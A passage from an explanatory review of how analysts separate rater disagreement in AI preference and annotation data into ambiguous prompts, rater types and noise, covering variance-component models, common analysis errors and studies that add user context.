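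The sum g + s_i replaces the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry model, and the other two terms let the odds differ between raters. The model has no separate noise term because the rater's choice is already random. Equivalently, chance adds a random amount with a variance of π²/3, or about 3.3, to the sum of all four terms, and the rater picks the first response if the result is positive. Analysts can compare the other variance components with that figure.

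*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) uses a crossed model. Seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories. In each pair, one story came from a language model trained to reason at length before answering, such as GPT-5, and the other from a language model without that training. The students chose the better story overall and on five qualities, such as empathy. The researchers fitted 18 crossed models, one for each combination of three language-model pairings and six questions. The annotator component was larger than the story-pair component in 12 of them, with medians of 0.38 and 0.28.

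A variance of 0.38 means a standard deviation of about 0.62. On an evenly matched pair, a student one standard deviation above the average would pick the reasoning model's story 65% of the time, and one equally far below would pick it 35% of the time. When the 3.3 for chance is included, the two medians are only about 10% and 7% of the total variance. But chance here may include more than guessing, because each student judged each pair only once. The model therefore had no separate interaction term, and stable disagreements about particular stories count as chance.

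Variance components on the log-odds scale can't be compared with those for labels coded +1 and −1. Suppose a rater's taste adds 1 to the log odds on every item. This raises her chance of choosing the response it favours from 50% to 73% on an item that splits other people evenly, but only from 95% to 98% on an item where 95% of people choose that response. Because the size of the change varies from item to item when labels are coded +1 and −1, part of what is a constant rater effect on the log-odds scale appears as interaction between rater and item.

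### How random order hides types

The students saw each pair of stories in random order, and the researchers coded each choice by whether the reasoning model's story won, not by its position on the screen. The annotator effect therefore measured each student's taste for the reasoning model's stories. One student chose them in 80% of pairs and another in only 37%.

If the researchers had coded the choices as left or right, the random order would have hidden this taste, just as it hides a taste for length. The annotator effect would then have measured only each annotator's tendency to pick the story on one side.

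Ratings on a scale also depend on how generous each annotator is. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) had three fluent Bangla speakers rate, from 1 to 5, how well emojis chosen by eight language models captured the emotion of 290 sentences. The annotators' average ratings were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, and these differences in generosity accounted for about 29% of the random variation in the ratings. The interaction of annotator and sentence accounted for another 23%. If the annotators had compared pairs of emoji summaries instead, generosity would have made no difference, because liking both options more doesn't change which one an annotator prefers.

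In ordinary preference data, the effect of rater types therefore appears in the interaction between item and rater. In World B, which has two length types, the item, rater and noise components are all zero and the interaction is 1. All four values are the same in World A, which has ambiguous prompts.

### Splitting the interaction

To separate the two worlds, the analyst has to ask how much of the interaction follows a pattern across items. Let x_i be some attribute of the first response minus the same attribute of the second, such as the difference in length in hundreds of words. Let t_j be rater j's taste for that attribute, measured from the average rater's taste. Then

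c_ij = t_j x_i + d_ij.

The product t_j x_i is the part of the interaction that a rater's type explains, and d_ij is the remainder specific to one rater and one item. Everyone shares the average taste, so it belongs to the item effect rather than the product. Swapping the two responses flips the sign of both x_i and the label but leaves t_j unchanged, so randomizing the response order no longer hides the taste. When several attributes matter, the model has one such product for each.

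A mixed model estimates the tastes by giving each rater her own slope on x_i. Sadab and Sakhawat did much the same with the number of emojis. For each extra emoji in a summary, one annotator's ratings rose by 0.329 points and another's by 0.085, while the third's fell by 0.024, which could be due to chance. One annotator's ranking of the eight language models correlated at 0.95 with the length of their output, and another's at −0.26. Different tastes for length therefore explain at least some of their disagreement about which model was best.

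If tastes are unrelated to which items a rater sees, the variance of the product is the variance of t_j multiplied by the average of x_i². The type component therefore depends on the items as well as the raters. Doubling every difference in length would quadruple the component on the log-odds scale, even if the raters and their tastes stayed the same.

Suppose that in the invented data, tastes for the measured attributes account for 0.10 of the interaction component of 0.35. The remainder is then 0.25. Each component except the item's adds half its size to the rate at which two raters disagree:

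| Source | Component | Percentage points of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.25 | 0 |
| Taste by attribute | 0.10 | 5 |
| Remainder | 0.25 | 12.5 |
| Occasion noise | 0.40 | 20 |
| Total | 1.00 | 37.5 |

Types explain 0.10/0.35, or 29%, of the persistent disagreement. If length is the only attribute and the gap in length is the same on every item, one rater's labels on two items, coded by whether the longer response won, have a covariance of 0.10. Her stable leanings on the two items have a correlation of 0.29, so both values match the figures above. If longer responses are also no more popular in general, she would make the same choice about length on only 55% of item pairs, against 50% by chance.

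### When nobody knows the attributes

The analyst must name the attributes in advance to make this split, but some models can find patterns without them. A latent class model, such as the one Heyman and Schaeken fitted to judgments about "some", sorts raters into a few groups and assumes that everyone in a group has the same probability of choosing the first response on a given item, so the interaction is also the same for everyone in the group. Each group has a separate probability for each item, so the model needs many labels per item and can't make predictions about an item that nobody has labelled yet.

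A low-rank factor model is less rigid. It expresses the interaction as a sum of a few products, u_j1 v_i1 + u_j2 v_i2 and so on, where the u's describe the rater and the v's describe the item. This is the taste-by-attribute model, except that the computer learns the attributes as well as the tastes. Latent classes are a special case in which only a few combinations of u's occur. An analyst might find that a learned factor tracks the length of a response, or how literally it takes the prompt. With enough factors, though, the model can reproduce any table of labels, including the remainder and the noise, so analysts should check it on labels that weren't used to fit it.

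To predict choices on new items, the model has to compute the v's from the text. Liu and colleagues describe a personalised reward model that does this using φ(x, A), the list of numbers that represents prompt x and response A inside a language model. In a small Llama model, the list has 4,096 numbers. The reward is wᵀΘφ(x, A), where w is a list of facts about the rater and the matrix Θ determines how those facts affect the reward. Restricting Θ to low rank means that raters can differ in only a few directions instead of 4,096, which makes the model practical with limited data.

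Other models give each item its own difficulty. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, proposed one called GLAD for combining the labels of online workers of unknown skill. It assumes that

log odds of a correct label = rater's ability / item's difficulty.

On a very difficult item, even the best raters are close to guessing. GLAD estimates abilities, difficulties and correct answers together. It estimates the answers from the current abilities and difficulties, uses those answers to update the abilities and difficulties, and repeats. Whitehill and colleagues tested it on 160 photographs that 20 workers had tried to sort into smiles of enjoyment and social smiles. GLAD agreed with certified experts on 78% of the photographs, compared with 72% for a majority vote.

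Unlike a photograph of a smile, a pair of chatbot responses may have no correct label. Given the labels from World B, GLAD could treat one of the two tastes as the truth and assign negative ability to the half of the raters with the other taste. Negative ability means reliably giving the wrong answer, and Whitehill and colleagues call such raters adversarial. In World A, no rater's labels predict the others' better than chance, so GLAD would estimate that the items are extremely difficult or that the raters have no ability. It couldn't distinguish an ambiguous prompt from a pair of equally good responses.

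GLAD lets raters differ only in how closely they follow a single set of correct answers. Liu and colleagues describe reward models with the same limitation, in which each annotator has a "rationality" parameter that multiplies every reward difference. Such models are useful for discounting careless raters, but they can't describe someone who agrees with the majority about accuracy and wants shorter answers than most.

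### What the remainder contains

In the invented data, the remainder is two and a half times as large as the type component. Raters who read the prompts differently and keep to their readings, as in World A, produce a remainder, but a remainder can also have other causes.

The most obvious things in the remainder are tastes that the analyst didn't measure. If length is the only attribute in the model, everything that raters feel about warmth ends up in the remainder. Part of a taste also ends up there if the analyst measured it badly, for example by counting words when raters care about detail. A rater who likes responses of 200 words and dislikes those of 50 or 600 has a stable preference, but a single slope for length can't describe it.

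Knowledge can also be specific to one rater and one item. Someone from Chongqing might spot a mistake in a response about hot pot that the other raters miss. She reads the prompt as they do and may share all their general tastes, but she'll choose differently from them each time she sees that item. Raters who repeat a remembered answer also enlarge the remainder, because they inflate τ.

Each relevant rater attribute the analyst adds moves variance from the remainder to the type component. The 0.25 is therefore an upper bound on how much different readings of a prompt contribute to the remainder, and their true contribution could be zero. The 29% for types would likewise rise if the analyst measured more of what raters care about.

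Even the upper bound covers only interpretations that a rater keeps each time they see a prompt and that follow no pattern across items. Some raters may take vague prompts literally and so choose shorter responses, which the model would treat as a preference for brevity. Raters who interpret a prompt anew each time they see it add to the occasion noise. Stating the user's intent could therefore remove more than the 12.5 points of disagreement that come from the remainder, or almost none. Having raters judge clarified versions of the same prompts would show how much it removes.

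## Which errors of analysis make one explanation look stronger than it is?

Six mistakes can lead analysts to overstate or understate how much disagreement ambiguous prompts or rater types cause. Most of the published examples come from studies in which people label texts as offensive, toxic or correct. Analysts of preference data use the same statistical models and can make the same mistakes.

### Differences between items read as disagreement

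Kellert, Kondury and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation*, analysed 6,323 answers that people in Ecuador and Peru gave to questions about COVID-19. Four students scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how well they matched official health guidance. In a mixed model with effects for questions and raters, questions accounted for 33.7% of the variance in scores, raters for 1.1% and the residual for 65.1%. Kellert and colleagues conclude that disagreement comes from difficult questions rather than from the raters.

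The question component measures how much the average score differs from one question to another, and raters can agree completely about those differences. Suppose people answer half the questions correctly 79% of the time and the other half 21% of the time, and every rater scores correct answers 1 and incorrect answers 0. The model would attribute 34% of the variance to questions, none to raters and 66% to the residual. These are almost the published figures, even though the raters in this example never disagree.

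The residual is so large partly because the model has an effect for each of the 25 questions but none for each answer. If one person answering knows the safe distance for avoiding infection and another doesn't, the difference between their scores goes into the residual, along with any real disagreement between raters. The 1.1% means only that the four raters were about equally generous on average. The paper's direct evidence on disagreement is weighted kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, which ranged from 0.42 to 0.70 on seven of the questions. The raters did disagree, but kappa doesn't show why.

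*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) contains a similar misreading. In one category of ratings, the standard deviation was 1.50 for items and 0.31 for annotators, and the paper infers that much of the disagreement is "item-specific". But both ratings of an item share the item effect, so a large item effect means the two ratings tend to be alike.

A simple test is whether the component could still be large if all the raters agreed. If so, the analyst needs a different component, such as the rater-by-item interaction, or a different outcome. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) uses the spread of ratings within each item, and finds that predictions from the item's features correlate moderately with the actual spread. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* models whether each label departs from the consensus. In its data, on whether one sentence follows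 from another, the variance was 0.55 for items and 0.09 for annotators. This item component does measure disagreement, since it is large when some items attract more dissent than others. But it doesn't establish ambiguity, because rater types also make some items more divisive.

### Many labels from one rater counted as many raters

For the POPQUORN dataset, Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, asked 262 Americans to rate the offensiveness of about 50 Reddit comments each on a five-point scale. They used a model with a random effect for each comment but none for each rater, and found several significant differences by race and age. For example, Black raters scored the same comments 0.18 points higher than Asian raters, with a standard error of 0.045. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) still cites the study as showing that demographics influence judgments of offensiveness.

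A harsh rater is likely to be harsh on all 50 comments. A model without a term for her harshness treats her ratings as 50 independent pieces of evidence about her demographic group. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) refitted the model with a random intercept for each rater, which accounts for that rater's general level of harshness. The estimated difference between Black and Asian raters stayed at about 0.18 or 0.19 points, but its standard error rose to 0.160, and no demographic difference remained significant.

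The size of the correction makes sense. If a share ρ of the variance comes from raters' general harshness once the comments' own averages are removed, then

true variance of a rater's average / variance assuming independence = 1 + (n − 1)ρ,

where n is the number of labels per rater. With 50 labels and a ρ of 0.24, the ratio is about 12.8. Standard errors should then be about 3.6 times as large, which matches the change that Maurer and colleagues found, and a rater's 50 labels provide about as much evidence about her group as four independent ones.

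Their main analysis used a prior that shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero. No rater characteristic remained as a main effect in POPQUORN or in a second dataset, Measuring Hate Speech. They suggest that adding the rater intercepts may directly explain why this result differs from the earlier POPQUORN finding. The groups may still differ. With the larger standard error, the 95% interval for the difference between Black and Asian raters runs from about −0.13 to 0.50 points.

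Some interactions between rater and item features remained. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters' scores. Interactions like this matter more than main effects in preference data, because a rater's general harshness cancels out when she compares two responses.

However, the interactions may repeat a version of the original mistake. Raters of the same age can differ in how strongly they react to hateful words. Maurer and colleagues gave each rater her own intercept but not her own slope on such features, partly because fitting the slopes was computationally infeasible. One older rater's strong reactions to many comments could therefore count as repeated evidence about older people. Another surviving interaction, between Hindu raters and non-standard words, seems to be due to the comments those raters happened to receive. When Maurer and colleagues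 split the raters of a third dataset, D3CODE, into two random halves, about half of the surviving effects appeared in both.

A paper that reports very precise group differences from a few hundred people may have treated repeated judgments by the same rater as independent. Including a rater intercept and, for interactions, a rater slope corrects this. A cruder alternative is to calculate one number per rater, such as how often they choose the longer response, and compare groups on those numbers.

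### One label per rater and item

Unless raters label the same items more than once, the crossed model can't separate stable disagreement from occasion noise, which is a rater's inconsistency from one time to the next. An analyst who treats the combined component as noise will underestimate the effects of both ambiguous prompts and differences between raters, while one who attributes it to ambiguity or subjectivity will count raters' lapses as meaningful disagreement.

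Asking annotators to review their own labels can change how their disagreement is interpreted. In the data that *From Ground Truth to Measurement* uses, annotators reviewed their own labels and explanations two months later. On items flagged as ambiguous, the odds that a label departed from the consensus were about nine times those on other items, but the odds that annotators later rejected their own label were 0.68 times those on other items. This suggests that many of the unusual labels were not slips. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers derived the ambiguity flag from the annotations themselves, which may account for some of the association.

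Analysts still need repeat labels even if they remove careless raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* compares how much each rater's answers varied within a theme with a random baseline for that rater. Most raters' answers varied less than their baseline, but the raters fell along a continuum, with no separate group of bad raters to remove.

Even with repeats, small samples bias estimates of persistent disagreement, τ, downward. The calculation subtracts the square of an item's average label. Saravanan and colleagues show that errors in this average make its square too large, which lowers the estimate of τ by (1 − μ²)/n on average, where μ is the true average and n is the number of labels used to estimate it. For an evenly split item with ten labels, the shortfall is 0.1, so if the true τ were also 0.1, the average estimate would be zero. Saravanan and colleagues provide a corrected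 estimator.

### Types fitted to too few labels

Suppose raters choose between longer and shorter responses by tossing a coin, and an analyst classifies each rater as a "long" or "short" type according to the majority of her choices. With five labels per rater, the types match 69% of the labels the analyst used to assign them. With 50, they match 56%. In both cases, they match 50% of the labels on new items.

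Recognising a person's habits can take many labels. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) trained a classifier to identify annotators from their labels and written explanations. It was right 57.3% of the time with one annotation and 96.4% of the time with the average of 50. A bare choice between two responses gives a classifier much less information than a written explanation.

Another weakness of clustering is that it divides raters into groups even if they vary continuously. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) clusters annotators using features such as how often they answer "yes" when asked about a text. For the Spanish annotators, two clusters scored higher than three (0.465 versus 0.349) on a standard measure of how well clusters separate. The study used three, partly because annotators' "yes" rates were then closer to their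 cluster's average, but adding a cluster usually has that effect whether or not the groups are real.

Testing on new labels exposes overfitting. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, fitted an existing personalised reward model, LoRe, to 200 users with a median of 225 comparisons each. LoRe predicted 99.5% of the choices in its training data but only 61% of held-out choices. A reward model without personalisation predicted 64% of the held-out choices.

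The test labels should also come from prompts that are not in the training data. If comparisons from one prompt appear in both training and test data, a model can score well by memorizing which response usually wins. Eldagla and colleagues therefore held out whole prompts, with all their responses, in their simulated data.

### Demographic groups as stand-ins for types

People of the same age or gender can want very different things from a chatbot. Suppose women like short answers slightly more than men do, by a fifth of a standard deviation of individual taste. If the two groups are equally large, gender explains only about 1% of the variation in taste. Researchers running a small study might find no gender effect and conclude that rater types don't exist, although 99% of the variation lies within each gender. The opposite mistake, called the ecological fallacy, is to assume that the average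 difference holds for every woman and man.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether demographic groups help a model predict how 5,002 annotators label comments for toxicity. Their model had a separate output layer for each annotator, and they added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they randomly reassigned annotators to groups while keeping the groups' relative sizes. The model never predicted labels significantly better with the real groups than with the random ones. For women's labels, the average accuracy score (macro F1) was 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with random ones.

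However, the model had already learned from each annotator's own labels, so demographics might still help predict the choices of a new rater who hasn't labeled anything. Orlikowski and colleagues also note that combinations of attributes might work better than single ones.

Studies of demographics also tend to make many comparisons. *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024) included a random intercept for each annotator and still found a significant gender effect, but the effect was no longer significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

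Attitudes may predict labels better than demographics do, but some attitude questions nearly repeat the labelling task. In a large toxicity dataset that Maurer and colleagues analysed in three samples, only two rater characteristics remained main effects in all three: whether the rater was fine with seeing that particular comment and whether the rater thought it should be removed. It is better to estimate rater types from choices on one set of items, check them on another, and only then test whether demographics or general attitudes predict the types. Even a real group difference could come from how people read the prompts rather than what they like.

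### Contested items removed before the analysis

Developers may discard items without a clear majority. Suppose raters split evenly on half the items, while on the other half 90% of raters prefer the same response. If a developer keeps only the items on which at least four out of five raters agree, 38% of the evenly split items remain, as do 92% of the others. The evenly split items fall from 50% of the data to 29%, and the ones that remain appear to have an average majority of 83%.

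This filter hides disagreement of both kinds, but other filters favour one explanation. In GoEmotions, a dataset of emotion labels, annotators could mark a text as very unclear instead of choosing an emotion, and they did so in 3,411 of 211,225 rows. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) argues that this response is neither a missing label nor a judgment that the text has no emotion. Deleting these rows removes some of the best evidence of ambiguity and makes rater differences look relatively more important.

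Researchers can also filter when they choose their material. Kellert and colleagues based their main comparisons on seven questions that were specific enough to compare with official guidance, which probably reduced ambiguity. Pei and Jurgens instead oversampled borderline comments because they expected raters' backgrounds to matter most there. This is a sensible way to look for rater effects, but it can't show how much disagreement those effects cause over ordinary comments.

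Splitting the data by level of agreement has the same drawback. Kellert and colleagues found that city dwellers gave better answers than rural people on questions with high agreement between raters, but worse ones on questions with medium agreement. They attribute such reversals to the instability of ambiguous material. But the two sets contain different questions, so rural people may have known more about some topics.

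Analysts should report the variance components before and after any filtering, and keep "unclear" as a separate response. If they oversampled contested items, they can weight the items to restore their original proportions. They should also check for missing labels. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, one annotator gave a core emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items, and much of the apparent disagreement was associated with those missing labels.

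### Running the analysis on data with no effect

An analyst can catch several of these mistakes by running the same procedure on data that contain no effect. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked AI models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down, using five prompt formats, and calculated that 87.6% of the variation in preferences between models depended on the format. In 200 simulated studies where the format had no effect, the same calculation gave 27.8% on average, and more than 36.5% in 5% of the studies. A result of 30% would therefore have been no evidence of an effect, even though it looks large.

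For disagreement between raters, the right null data depend on the claim:

| Claim to test | Change to the data | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Raters have types | Swap raters' names at random within each item, keeping repeat labels together | Each item's votes and each pair of repeats |
| Demographic groups differ | Swap demographic profiles between whole raters | Each rater's labels |
| Disagreement is persistent | Draw every label independently from its item's vote share | Each item's average, approximately |

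The first change creates a version of World A, where a rater's choices don't carry over between items. If the analysis still finds rater types, the method has produced them. *Less Is Personal* (2026) uses a related check for personalised language models, reassigning records to different users without changing their contents. The second change should keep each rater's labels together, because shuffling demographic profiles separately for each label would break up the raters' habits and repeat the mistake of treating their labels as independent.

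An analyst who checks a model by replacing raters' choices with coin tosses should do so before any other processing. Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe's published code formatted preferred responses as plain text but rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks. A model could identify the winner from the punctuation, and its accuracy on held-out data was about 98%. After they fixed the formatting, accuracy fell to about 59%. If someone had replaced the choices with coin tosses before the formatting step, the model would still have predicted nearly all of them instead of about half, which would have revealed the fault.

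Replacing a person's data with someone else's is a weaker check, because the two people may have dealt with different subjects. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Veltman and Nikolich (2026) studied a model that uses a person's past articles to categorise news. Category labels alone reproduced 86% of the accuracy gap between the person's own history and a random user's. When the substitute history had matching labels and similar text, the gap shrank to 0.9 percentage points. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) makes a closer comparison for human preference judgments by using examples from other evaluators of the same items. In this study of 21 evaluators, the evaluator's own examples still gave better predictions.

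A method that finds no effect in null data might also miss real effects, so the analyst should plant an effect and check whether the method detects it. Eldagla and colleagues did this with PRISM by giving two groups of simulated users opposite preferences about real pairs of responses. With 15 comparisons per user, their method's accuracy on new comparisons was 83% with the planted preferences and 54% without them. In the original PRISM data, they found no reliable benefit from modelling individual users. Rater differences as strong as the planted ones are therefore unlikely, at least in a form the method can detect, but it could have missed weaker differences.

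## How much disagreement has been traced to prompts and task wording?

Researchers who read through disputed items attributed about a fifth of the disputes to underspecified prompts. Telling raters more about what the user wanted reduced disagreement modestly. Both results are rough, and much of the remaining disagreement may be over responses that people find about equally good.

### Causes assigned by reading the items

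Zhang and colleagues, who classified the PostgreSQL and necklace items, first defined disagreement. In MultiPref, they kept the pairs on which raters picked different winners, unless no rater had more than a slight preference. That left 39% of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, they treated a one-point gap between two helpfulness scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one, which left 24% of about 12,000 pairs. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who thought it significantly better.

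They drew up a list of ten causes from 100 disputed items in each dataset. These are the shares of disputed items they assigned to each:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of capability | 4% | 4% |
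| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to 161% and 162%, so disputed items have more than one cause on average. The 20% for underspecified tasks is therefore the share of disputed items in which a vague prompt played some part, and vague prompts could account for less than 20% of the disagreement. Items with a vague prompt as a cause make up about 8% of all pairs in MultiPref and 5% in HelpSteer2. The samples are also small, and a share of 20% in a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

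To check the categories, three of the researchers each coded 50 new items from each dataset. Their Cohen's kappa on the full set of causes was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This agreement is moderate, even though the three had helped write the definitions. Each cause's share of disagreements also depends on which prompts a dataset contains. MultiPref includes prompts from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data, which probably explains why disagreements over two refusals are common in MultiPref and absent from HelpSteer2.

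Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from "individual predilections" rather than annotators' errors. Their evidence against errors is better than their evidence for predilections, because showing predilections would require looking at each rater's choices on several items. The data would have allowed this, since MultiPref's 189 raters labelled about 225 items each and HelpSteer2's roughly 1,000 raters labelled about 75 each. But the study didn't track raters across items, so its style categories describe pairs of responses and don't establish rater types.

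As with the necklace item, whether a disagreement counts as a vague prompt or a difference in taste depends partly on definitions. Zhang and colleagues classify a dispute over how technical an explanation of Schrödinger's cat should be as one about complexity, a kind of response style. But a rater might choose the simpler explanation because she assumes the user is a beginner.

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) treat much of what Zhang and colleagues call style as information missing from underspecified queries, including the desired length, format, level of detail and the user's expertise. They had GPT-4o sort 3,580 queries from five datasets, allowing several labels per query. GPT-4o labelled only 1.9% as ambiguous in the narrow sense of having several meanings, such as "What is a transformer?", 18% as lacking essential information, and 76% as open-ended.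 Whether vague prompts are rare or normal therefore depends on whether the definition includes open-ended queries.

Some disagreements don't fit either explanation well. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) describes a MultiPref item in which the user asks whether a language model would need a body to be sentient. One response says no, the other says the question is open, and the annotators split over which is better. The question is clear enough. The annotators may hold different views about sentience, or one of them may dislike confident answers to philosophical questions.

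Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models to predict which items would divide raters. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best models scored about 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, so an item's text partly predicts disagreement. They then used one of these models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a collection of real users' requests. By their count, 16% involved an underspecified task and 42% involved one chatbot complying where another refused. No panel of raters labelled these prompts, so the disagreement is only predicted, but underspecified tasks again account for a minority of cases.

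### The same items in two formats

If an item itself causes disagreement, raters should tend to disagree about it in any labelling format. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 720 items from Anthropic's dataset, half from the helpfulness part and half from the harmlessness part. Their 33 raters came from a graduate computer science course. The raters scored single responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the same responses in pairs, choosing one or neither and saying how much better it was. Each item had the same two raters in both formats. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

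Overall agreement was similar in the two formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons, but the raters disagreed about different items. The size of the disagreement on an item in one format correlated at only 0.2 with its size in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two raters were at least three points apart, which happened in 9.8% of ratings and 13% of comparisons. The overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. They conclude that very few items are ambiguous in every format and that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the items.

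With two raters per item, though, chance has a large effect on which items look ambiguous. Suppose 45% of the items are ambiguous in both formats, and the two raters have a one-in-four chance of differing by three points on each of these items, independently in each format, but never do so on the other items. Each format would then flag about 11% of the items, and the second would flag only a quarter of those flagged by the first. This matches the observed overlap, even though the format has no effect in this example.

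The example assumes that raters interpret an ambiguous item afresh each time. Two raters who kept to opposite readings, or who had opposite tastes, would tend to disagree in both formats, which would raise the overlap. The low overlap is therefore stronger evidence against stable differences between raters than against ambiguity. It is still weak evidence, because differences in how generously raters score affect ratings but not comparisons.

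Raters made the same choice in both formats 60% of the time, hardly more often than two different raters agreed within a format (54% for ratings and 59% for comparisons). Dsouza and Kovatchev take this as a sign that the two formats may measure different things. But their study also didn't have raters repeat the task in the same format, so it can't show how much of the inconsistency came from the change of format. Some of it is probably occasion noise, the variation in a rater's choices from one occasion to the next. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters repeated 75 comparisons in the same format after three days and favoured the same response only 68% of the time.

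The format mattered more in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), where experts judging aesthetics agreed more when they compared pairs than when they gave scores. The correlation between an expert's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for scores. The experts also used the scale differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and one expert gave the highest or lowest score 10% of the time, while another did so 81% of the time.

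Task wording can also determine whether a vague prompt causes disagreement. Xu and Jurgens point out that the same text may be ambiguous under one formulation of the task and clear under another. People disagree about which response to the PostgreSQL prompt is more helpful, but they would presumably not disagree about which is more harmful.

Clearer instructions are the obvious remedy for that kind of disagreement, but measurements of how much they remove are hard to find. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a study in which researchers revised their guidelines after a pilot with about 50 samples, then had five annotators label each sample. All five gave different labels only about 1% of the time, which the paper cites as evidence that unclear guidelines were not the main cause of the remaining disagreement. But the low rate doesn't support that conclusion, because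 a guideline with two readings would split the annotators into two groups, and five-way splits would be rare however badly the guideline was written. Comparing agreement before and after the revision would be a better check.

### Telling raters what the user wanted

A more direct test of the ambiguous-prompt explanation is to supply the missing information and measure agreement again. In 2024, Pitis and colleagues gave reward models this added context and found that existing models benefited from it but didn't make full use of it. In their synthetic data, the added fact always settles which response is better, so the result can't be used to estimate how often people disagree because such a fact is missing.

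Malaviya and colleagues tested the effect of added context on human raters. They had language models write follow-up questions and answers for vague queries, with about nine questions per query on average. For "Is coffee good for you?", the added context might be that the user has hypertension. Using 100 queries and three pairs of chatbots, they had three people judge each pair of responses in one of three conditions: no context, context for the raters only, or context for both the raters and the chatbots. The table gives the percentage of labels that matched the majority label for the item.

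| Chatbots compared | No context | Raters see context | Raters and chatbots see context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7 | 75.0 | 76.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0 | 71.3 | 74.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3 | 74.0 | 74.3 |

Agreement rose in every row, but only the rise from 66.0 to 74.7 was statistically significant. The middle column is the fairest comparison because the chatbots in the last column wrote new responses. Gains in the middle column ranged from 2.7 to 5.3 points, and none was significant.

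The percentages overstate how much the raters agreed. Three people choosing at random between two responses would match their own majority 75% of the time, because at least two of them must agree. If each also declared a tie 10% of the time, the figure would be 69%. Without context, the raters agreed about as often as they would have by guessing. The average gain in the middle column is about four percentage points. This means the rate at which two raters disagreed fell about eight points from near 60%, so most of the disagreement remained.

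Several features of the experiment make it hard to isolate the effect of context. Different people judged each condition, so the experiment can't show whether context changed any individual's judgement. Raters with context also had to check whether each response satisfied each follow-up answer before choosing, and this shared checklist could have raised agreement by itself. The choice of chatbots could instead have limited agreement, because each pair held neighbouring places on a public leaderboard and many of their responses may have been too close in quality for any context to separate.

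When raters had context, written reasons based on style, tone, length and other surface features became less common, by five to seven percentage points across human and AI evaluators. Without context, raters may fall back on their own taste because they don't know what the user needs. But the context often specified length or format too, which leaves less room for a rater's own taste. So disagreement could also fall among raters who had understood the original request in the same way but wanted different amounts of text.

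The AI evaluators, five language models that check responses against a list of requirements, responded more strongly than people did, with significant gains in all three rows. Their results are a poor guide to how human raters would behave.

More recent studies show raters the context but don't measure its effect. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) gave six annotators a description of the user with each coding prompt and told them to judge which response served that user better, which should help limit the influence of their own tastes. The annotators had only two items in common, too few to estimate agreement. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators read 400 short descriptions of a user's situation and judged whether a known preference of the user applied. They agreed 99% of the time. When they selected all the acceptable replies, they chose exactly the same set only 62% of the time. Matching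 a whole set is a strict test, but the gap suggests that people can agree about what a user wants and still differ over which replies provide it.

In a similar example from *BenchPreS* (2026), three annotators judged whether a chatbot should apply a user's stored preference in a given setting, and the researchers discarded every case without a unanimous verdict. The discarded cases included distinctive formatting in a formal message, which one annotator may find readable and another inappropriate, even though both know the message is formal. The researchers don't report how many such cases they dropped, and neither they nor the other two teams compared agreement with and without the added information.

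### When both responses are acceptable

Raters can also disagree because they have to pick a winner even when neither response seems better to them. Dsouza and Kovatchev let raters choose neither response, which gives an idea of how much this could matter. Two raters gave the same answer on 59% of items and picked opposite responses on 19%. On the other 22%, one rater chose a response and the other chose neither.

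Overall, 20% of the answers were "neither". If the form had required a choice and those raters had picked at random, raters would have made opposite choices on about 35% of items instead of 19%. Nearly half of the apparent conflict would then have come from people with no preference. Agreement would also have fallen to about 65%, the low figure that Pitis and colleagues cite for preference data, although that match may be a coincidence.

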